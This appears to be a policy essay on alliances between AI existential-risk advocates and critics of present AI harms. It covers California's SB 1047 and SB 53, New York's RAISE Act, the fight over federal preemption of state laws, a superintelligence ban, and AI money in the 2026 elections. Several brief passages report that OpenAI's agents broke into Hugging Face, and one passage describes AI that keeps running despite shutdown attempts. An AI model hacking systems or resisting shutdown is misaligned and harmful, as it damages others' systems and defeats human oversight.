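Critics of AI companies and existential-risk advocates can oppose the same companies without sharing a goal. Bristow and colleagues think the two groups disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control. Advocates tend to think this will eventually be possible, while critics think it very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The groups also differ in their values, since advocates usually want to protect the greatest number of people and critics usually put the worst-off first. These differences matter less for an audit law than for a ban on superintelligence, which would require critics to work hard to prevent something they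 don't expect to happen.

#### A truce is cheaper, but still has a price

Häggström, who places himself on the safety side, found that nearly all demands for the other camp to be quiet came from people working on present harms. He had expected such demands from both camps. Existential-risk advocates may have had less to complain about because they already had the attention of donors and ministers. Bristow and colleagues record that some advocates have dismissed present harms as "pet issues", which is about as unfriendly as telling people to be quiet. Häggström himself looks for psychological reasons why his opponents don't accept the danger, which most of them would probably find unflattering.

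Bristow and colleagues suggest that people on each side say publicly when they agree with the other. A critic of hype might admit that some recent progress is real, and an existential-risk advocate might defend work on discrimination against colleagues who sneer at it. Doing this takes no money and leaves both sides independent, though people may lose friends over it. It also shouldn't stop anybody from asking about a partner's donors.

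### Why some advocates don't want an anti-AI movement

Existential-risk advocates also have doubts about a closer alliance. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the suggestion that they should simplify their message by opposing AI in general, including AI art and robotic weapons. They want as many people as possible to support a ban on superintelligence, including people who like self-driving cars or AI in schools, and each extra demand would give some supporters a reason to leave.

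They compare this with the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union each thought the other was a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear war as a separate danger. This let them set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agree on treaties to stop nuclear weapons spreading, without first approving of each other's way of life.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they will work with anyone on superintelligence, and they encourage people who care about other AI issues to pursue them separately. This is a reasonable way to build support for a ban, but critics focused on present harms would be helping to pass a law that leaves every existing product in use and getting only encouragement in return. A fairer arrangement, which the Cold War comparison doesn't rule out, would keep the issues in separate bills and have each side support the other's.

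Landau-Taylor also describes a fear that the advocates could lose control of their own terms. People worried about extinction once called their field "AI safety", until others began using the name for concerns such as misinformation and bias. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. He thinks opportunists can easily use a movement that can't enforce a common position, and that AI companies did so by taking its money and researchers. His claim that earlier warnings sped up the race applies whether or not advocates have allies, but if he's right, a present-harms group that repeated those warnings would share some of the responsibility.

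A general campaign against AI could quickly divide people, as the split among unions shows. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reports that unions like the construction work from data centres but dislike the prospect of AI replacing other jobs. According to Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, unions of nurses, professors and flight attendants supported Sanders's moratorium, while the building trades opposed any. The electricians' union asked its members to post that bans "would eliminate good-paying union jobs". An audit law wouldn't force unions to take sides on this.

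### How a union might decide

In a hypothetical case, a union is campaigning for a state law that would require independent audits of the software employers use to hire, schedule and dismiss people. A group of existential-risk advocates offers to join the campaign if the bill also covers tests of the most capable AI models.

A state law is a realistic goal. In Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, Shuler says state legislatures are "really where the game is", because so little is happening in Washington. A new poll by her federation found that workers trust unions more than anyone else to protect them from AI's effects. The federation has an interest in that result, but if it's true, a union that chose the wrong partner could lose that trust, which is the most valuable thing it has to lose.

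If the union thinks its own bill has a 20% chance of passing and values a law with workplace audits at 100 points, campaigning alone is worth 20 points on average.

Joint support would raise the chance from 20% to 35%. Ten of the extra 15 percentage points would come from legislators who worry about extinction but have no interest in labour law. The other five would come from the advocates' supporters writing to their legislators in districts where the union has few members.

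The union would also lose some control over the bill. If the joint bill passes, there's a 30% chance that lawmakers will have dropped the workplace audits to satisfy employers, leaving a law worth only 10 points to the union. The joint bill would be worth 73 points on average if it passed, so a 35% chance of passing makes it worth about 25.6. Some members would also resent hearing about human extinction while software was cutting their hours, and might ignore the union's next appeal. If the union subtracts 3 points for that loss of trust, joint support is worth 22.6 points. That is slightly better than campaigning alone, but small changes in the facts would reverse the choice.

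| What the union learns | Separate campaigns | Joint support | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20 | 22.6 | Joint |
| The advocates' supporters live in the wrong districts, so the joint bill has a 30% chance | 20 | 18.9 | Separate |
| The chance of losing the workplace audits is 50% | 20 | 16.3 | Separate |
| The loss of trust would cost 8 points | 20 | 17.6 | Separate |
| The advocates would lobby just as hard for the wider bill without a formal alliance | 25.6 | 22.6 | Separate |
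| The advocates promise to oppose any version without workplace audits | 20 | 27.6 | Joint |

The last row assumes that the promise reduces the bill's chance of passing from 35% to 32%, because it rules out some compromises, but reduces the chance of losing the workplace audits from 30% to 5%. The union still does much better with the promise. It should probably spend more time negotiating the terms than estimating how many votes its partner might bring.

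If the advocates would lobby for the wider bill anyway, an alliance adds no votes, and the union can avoid upsetting its members by campaigning separately. A joint campaign would then make sense only if it gave the union more control over the bill's final text.

How much trust a union loses depends heavily on who its members are and what else its partner campaigns for. If the advocates also wanted to stop data centres, a union of electricians might lose 8 points or more, while a nurses' union that already supported a moratorium might lose almost nothing. Sharing a message with the advocates would be riskier for either union than supporting the bill, because its officers would have to defend claims about extinction that they had never discussed with their members.

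Before it decides, the union can find out most of this by surveying its members, asking undecided legislators what would change their votes, and comparing where the advocates' supporters live with the districts it needs. It can also ask the advocates to put the promise in writing. If they refuse, the union should assume that they might accept a bill without workplace audits.

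## What have joint campaigns won and lost?

In 2024, California's unions and existential-risk advocates campaigned for the same AI bill. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. Similar alliances have since won milder laws and fought Congress over whether states may pass such laws. Arnold and Toner wrote in the summer of 2024 that unlikely allies can have outsize influence in Washington, and these campaigns are a rough test of that claim.

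### California's first attempt, SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes such as AI-assisted attacks on the power grid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers of the most advanced models would have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

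Three groups sponsored SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns on catastrophic risk, Encode Justice organised young people, and Economic Security California Action works mostly on incomes and corporate power. Their joint press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), indicates what each kind of supporter contributed. More than 70 academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and over 120 employees of frontier AI developers supplied expertise. Much of the popular support came from groups with other main concerns, including the service workers' union SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. Accountable Tech, better known for campaigning against social media companies, collected 7,000 signatures. More than 4,000 people phoned the governor's office in September.

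The bill offered most of these partners little on their own issues. It was about weapons, cyberattacks and automated crime, and it didn't regulate software used to hire or dismiss people. But a union can more easily endorse another group's bill when its own are already advancing, and SAG-AFTRA had separate bills that year restricting digital copies of performers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed them twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047.

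Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for important decisions or with sensitive data. A present-harms critic might make a similar objection. A bill that also covered hiring or benefits software would have been harder to reject on that ground.

Newsom may have vetoed the bill for reasons other than the one he gave, though. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) notes near the start that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. (*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists OpenAI as a supporter, which contradicts both news reports.) Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's member of Congress, also opposed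 it. Newsom told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on a bill like this could depend on how persuasive the last caller had been. After winning over the legislature, the coalition may have lost because its opponents were better able to reach him.

### What changed with SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), lists Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047, among the reviewers of its draft. It also lists Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that AI is an extinction threat. Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto.

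| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and send it to the attorney general | Publish one and follow it |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report to the state |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required every year | Not required |
| Penalties | Could apply to harm a model caused | Up to $1 million for breaking the law's own rules |

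Two of the three sponsors were the same for both bills, so the alliance doesn't explain why SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. The most likely explanation is that SB 53 required much less. It also followed the advice of experts the governor had appointed, which would have made another veto awkward. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whereas it had said only that SB 1047 was good on balance.

The coalition still deserves some credit. Wiener said after the veto that the debate had forced the big developers to specify what protections they could offer, and a year later SB 53 required them to publish their safety plans. SB 1047 may have made SB 53 look moderate, as a radical group can make another group look moderate. But nobody has shown that Newsom would have vetoed SB 53 if the stronger bill had never existed.

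### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it rewritten along the lines of SB 53. More than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they blamed on chatbots or social media, asked her to sign the bill without changes. She signed it in December only after legislators agreed to weaken it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

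The parents' letter is a striking case of people with a present-day grievance supporting a law about catastrophes, but it didn't save the ban on releasing dangerous models. In both states, campaigners got a strong bill through the legislature, but the governor, who had to consider the state's economy, kept the strongest parts from becoming law.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that state laws in California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois will keep setting the rules companies must follow. Illinois legislators have also considered SB 315. If enough large states require the same thing, a company will probably do it everywhere, so a campaign in one state can affect what companies do in others.

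### The 99 to 1 vote, and what came after

All of this would have been pointless if Congress had banned state AI laws, as Republican leaders proposed in 2025. The proposal began as a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, but its supporters cut it to five years and applied it only to states seeking federal broadband grants (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

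The broad alliance against the ban included consumer groups, Democratic senators and Republican governors. AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) calls Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, instrumental in defeating the ban. Existential-risk advocates also opposed it, including the Alliance for Secure AI, a new nonprofit run by a former Tea Party organiser. The group spent at least $100,000 on advertisements about advanced AI, with different versions for left-wing and right-wing audiences.

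But many of the senators who explained their votes cited child safety, copyright, and Washington overruling the states. Critics of AI's present harms and defenders of states' rights seem to have done most of the persuading. Existential-risk advocates still benefited, because the vote left California free to enact SB 53. The alliance may therefore have helped them more than it helped their partners.

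The victory was less secure than it looked from the margin. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the ban in the Senate, voted to remove it only once its defeat was clear. By November, House leaders were trying to attach a new version to the annual defence bill, but that failed too. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband money. It also reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

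None of this could repeal a state law, but it coincided with a serious defeat for present-harms critics. In 2024, Colorado had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, as saying that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The coalition had beaten a national ban that would have blocked Colorado's original law, but it couldn't keep the state from replacing that law.

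#### The FRONTIER Act

The fight then moved to a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June, a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers whose training runs use more than 10^26 calculations. It would require incident reports and independent audits, but would stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas. It would keep most state protections for children in place.

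Existential-risk advocates could easily have abandoned their partners over this bill, which offered them national rules for the largest developers but would take away states' power to pass stronger ones. The Alliance for Secure AI instead asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, which is roughly what EPIC wanted too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, wanted the same for many issues. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said of the proposed limit on state laws (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

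On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version in which stronger state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that it would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The outline gives both camps something they asked for. Another obvious explanation for the changes, besides campaigning, is that Trahan's party had won control of Congress sixteen days earlier and no longer needed to compromise as much. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, so the improved bill may lose its Republican author.

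### The statement that Steve Bannon and Prince Harry signed

The Future of Life Institute assembled the most unusual of these alliances in October 2025. Its statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon and Prince Harry signed, along with Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others. Signing required almost nothing of them, and each brought an audience that might not listen to some of the others. Bannon, for example, may reach people who distrust computer scientists.

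No government has adopted a ban, but legislators have introduced two. In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel proposed one as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The act would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

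The statement made the phrase familiar and showed politicians that they would not be alone. But the American bill came eleven months later, and in the last two of those months OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning. Those events explain the bill's timing better than the statement does.

They may also help explain why Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat, changed his position. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans, but by autumn 2026 he was co-sponsoring a ban on superintelligence. Khanna, his district's voters, or both had become more worried.

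The alliance has had less success on the right. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Bannon and Sanders spoke separately at the same Washington event in September. But all the sponsors Crowell & Moring names for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act are on the left. Trump has since written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

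Turning a one-sentence demand into law also brings back disagreements that its signatories, including Bannon and Wozniak, had avoided, such as which systems to ban. The American bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running despite attempts to shut it down. OpenAI and Anthropic say their models already do the first to some extent, and OpenAI's agents did the second in July. The ban may apply to nothing that exists if a system has to meet every criterion, but it could cover products that millions of people use if one is enough.

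### Did campaign money decide the 2026 elections?

Both sides of the argument over AI regulation spent heavily, and on a similar scale, on November's midterms. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, puts spending by Leading the Future, the network funded by AI investors and executives, at $54 million or more. Public First, which supports stricter rules, says it spent over $63 million.

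However, their money came largely from the AI industry. Anthropic had given half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the group's fundraising arm, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. A union or civil rights group that joined this side would be relying on an AI company's money for a campaign to regulate AI companies.

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won (about 85%), with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg reported. Public First backed 17, and 10 won (59%). Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that voters preferred light regulation. Public First spent about $3.7 million per candidate, and Leading the Future spent about $1.1 million.

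Individual races are more informative.

| Candidate | Main AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democratic primary, New York | $15 million for him from Public First, $8 million against from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee, Democratic primary, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her from Public First | Won |
| Scott Wiener, Democrat, San Francisco | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
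| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Over $300,000 for him from Leading the Future, in the primaries | Won |
| Darline Graham, Republican, South Carolina (Senate) | $4.8 million for her from two pro-industry committees | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Pro-industry money for him, Guardrails Alliance against | Lost |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, Los Angeles | Guardrails Alliance against him | Lost |

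The figures for Foushee, Moskowitz and Graham come from Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. The figures for Wiener, Flint and Gomez come from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose the industry's committees.

Party explains the November results better than AI policy does, so it would be a mistake to call the Democrats' victory a vote for AI safety. Democrats took the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Democrats funded by the AI industry won, including Moskowitz, and so did Democrats funded by safety advocates, including Wiener. Several Republicans whom Public First supported lost, as did Graham and Flint, whom its rivals supported.

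AI may still have helped the Democrats to win. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, including 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. The question combined the two subjects, and concern about electricity bills probably explains much of the response. Two-thirds of voters also said that AI would do society more harm than good. But the reasons voters give in exit polls are often justifications for choices they would have made anyway.

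Primaries are a better test, because both candidates belong to the same party. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his even though he had nearly twice as much money from AI groups behind him as against him. The industry had spent $8 million to beat him, and his loss was a defeat for the safety campaign. But it made OpenAI's employees so angry that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future. The venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also said he wouldn't give again.

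Foushee's primary shows how campaign money can strain an alliance. She co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, and Public First, which Anthropic has funded, helped her defeat Nida Allam, a challenger from the left. Many of the critics of AI's present harms whom existential-risk advocates would like as partners are also on the left, and may not have welcomed Anthropic's money in that race.

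Funding a candidate's campaign doesn't guarantee the candidate's support on policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates the group helped most, said after winning that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

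### What the new Congress says it will do

Several people behind state AI laws will be in Congress, including Wiener, who takes over Pelosi's seat, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's law. Democrats will introduce many new AI bills in January 2027, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* lists their three main aims: protection for consumers from higher electricity bills, independent safety assessments of advanced models, and clearer liability when AI causes harm. These aims include something for each of the groups that campaigned against the industry.

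Other proposals deal more directly with catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, as SB 1047 would have. Khanna plans to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants to ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence.

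Passing any of them will be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats agree, they need four Republicans. Trump opposes mandatory federal limits, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes and the Democrats stay united, that requires 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. The need for Republican votes is the strongest practical argument for keeping the alliance open to the right. Partly for that reason, the cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, might matter more than its size suggests. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has already joined a Democrat in proposing liability for companies whose AI agents hack others.

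Democrats don't all agree. Some want a federal institute to set standards, while others want a licence like a bank's. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from them. According to National Law Review, children's online safety and chip export controls have the best chance of passing. If that is right, the first joint victories in the new Congress may do more for parents and China hawks than for people worried about extinction, although limits on chips could also slow AI training in China.

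### What did existential-risk advocates add?

Joint campaigns clearly added expertise and, in 2026, money. It is harder to find votes they won that nobody else could have. Much of the popular support for SB 1047 came from unions and actors, and in the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, the arguments about children and states' rights mattered most. Some legislators now seem motivated by catastrophic risk itself, but the incidents of summer 2026 probably persuaded more of them than any campaign did.

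It is clearer that existential-risk advocates would have had trouble winning these fights alone, since they had no way to interest thousands of union members or worried parents in a threshold of 10^26 calculations. Arnold and Toner's advice has served these advocates well so far, but it has done less for their partners, at least in the resulting laws.

| Law or bill | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Status in early December 2026 |
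|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Yes | Little, apart from protection for whistleblowers | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Yes | Little | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act | No | Discrimination | Replaced by a weaker law |
| Texas's AI law | No | AI that encourages suicide or crime; undisclosed AI in health care | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Little, but it leaves state child protections in place | Trahan is rewriting it |
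| CLAIM Act | Some | Would let people sue developers for harm | Draft |

Most of these laws address one kind of danger or the other, so the two camps have mostly supported separate laws. The CLAIM Act comes closest to covering both, because it would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be illegal for a person. California had already dropped that kind of liability, along with outside audits and the shutdown requirement, when it replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

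None of the partners in these campaigns seems to have said publicly that it lost members or donors by taking part, but this is weak evidence that none did, because organisations rarely advertise such losses. Control of the message varied between campaigns. The sponsors' press release on SB 1047 was almost entirely about catastrophe, even though unions had joined the campaign, whereas the public case against the federal ban was mostly about present harms and states' rights. In each fight, the group whose argument lawmakers were ready to hear did most of the talking.

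### When an AI company supports the law

Anthropic's support for SB 53 gives some reason to suspect that the law is harmless to the company. Anthropic had published its own safety policy long before the law required one, so it had little to lose from making its rivals do the same. SB 53 also lets a company rewrite its policy if it publishes and explains the changes. The law was in force in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it didn't require OpenAI to stop training.

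But a company's support doesn't prove that a law is weak. Anthropic also cautiously supported SB 1047, even though that bill included liability, audits and a shutdown requirement. A careful company may want strict rules because they stop less careful competitors from undercutting it, which is also the reasoning behind a conditional pause. It may also simply agree with the law.

It is more useful to ask what a company would have to do differently the day after the law took effect. Under SB 53, Anthropic probably had to do some paperwork and report serious incidents. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, it would have to pause its main line of work. WYSO reports that leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic now support letting independent watchdogs assess how they develop AI. Campaigners could test that support by asking whether the watchdogs would be allowed to stop a training run.
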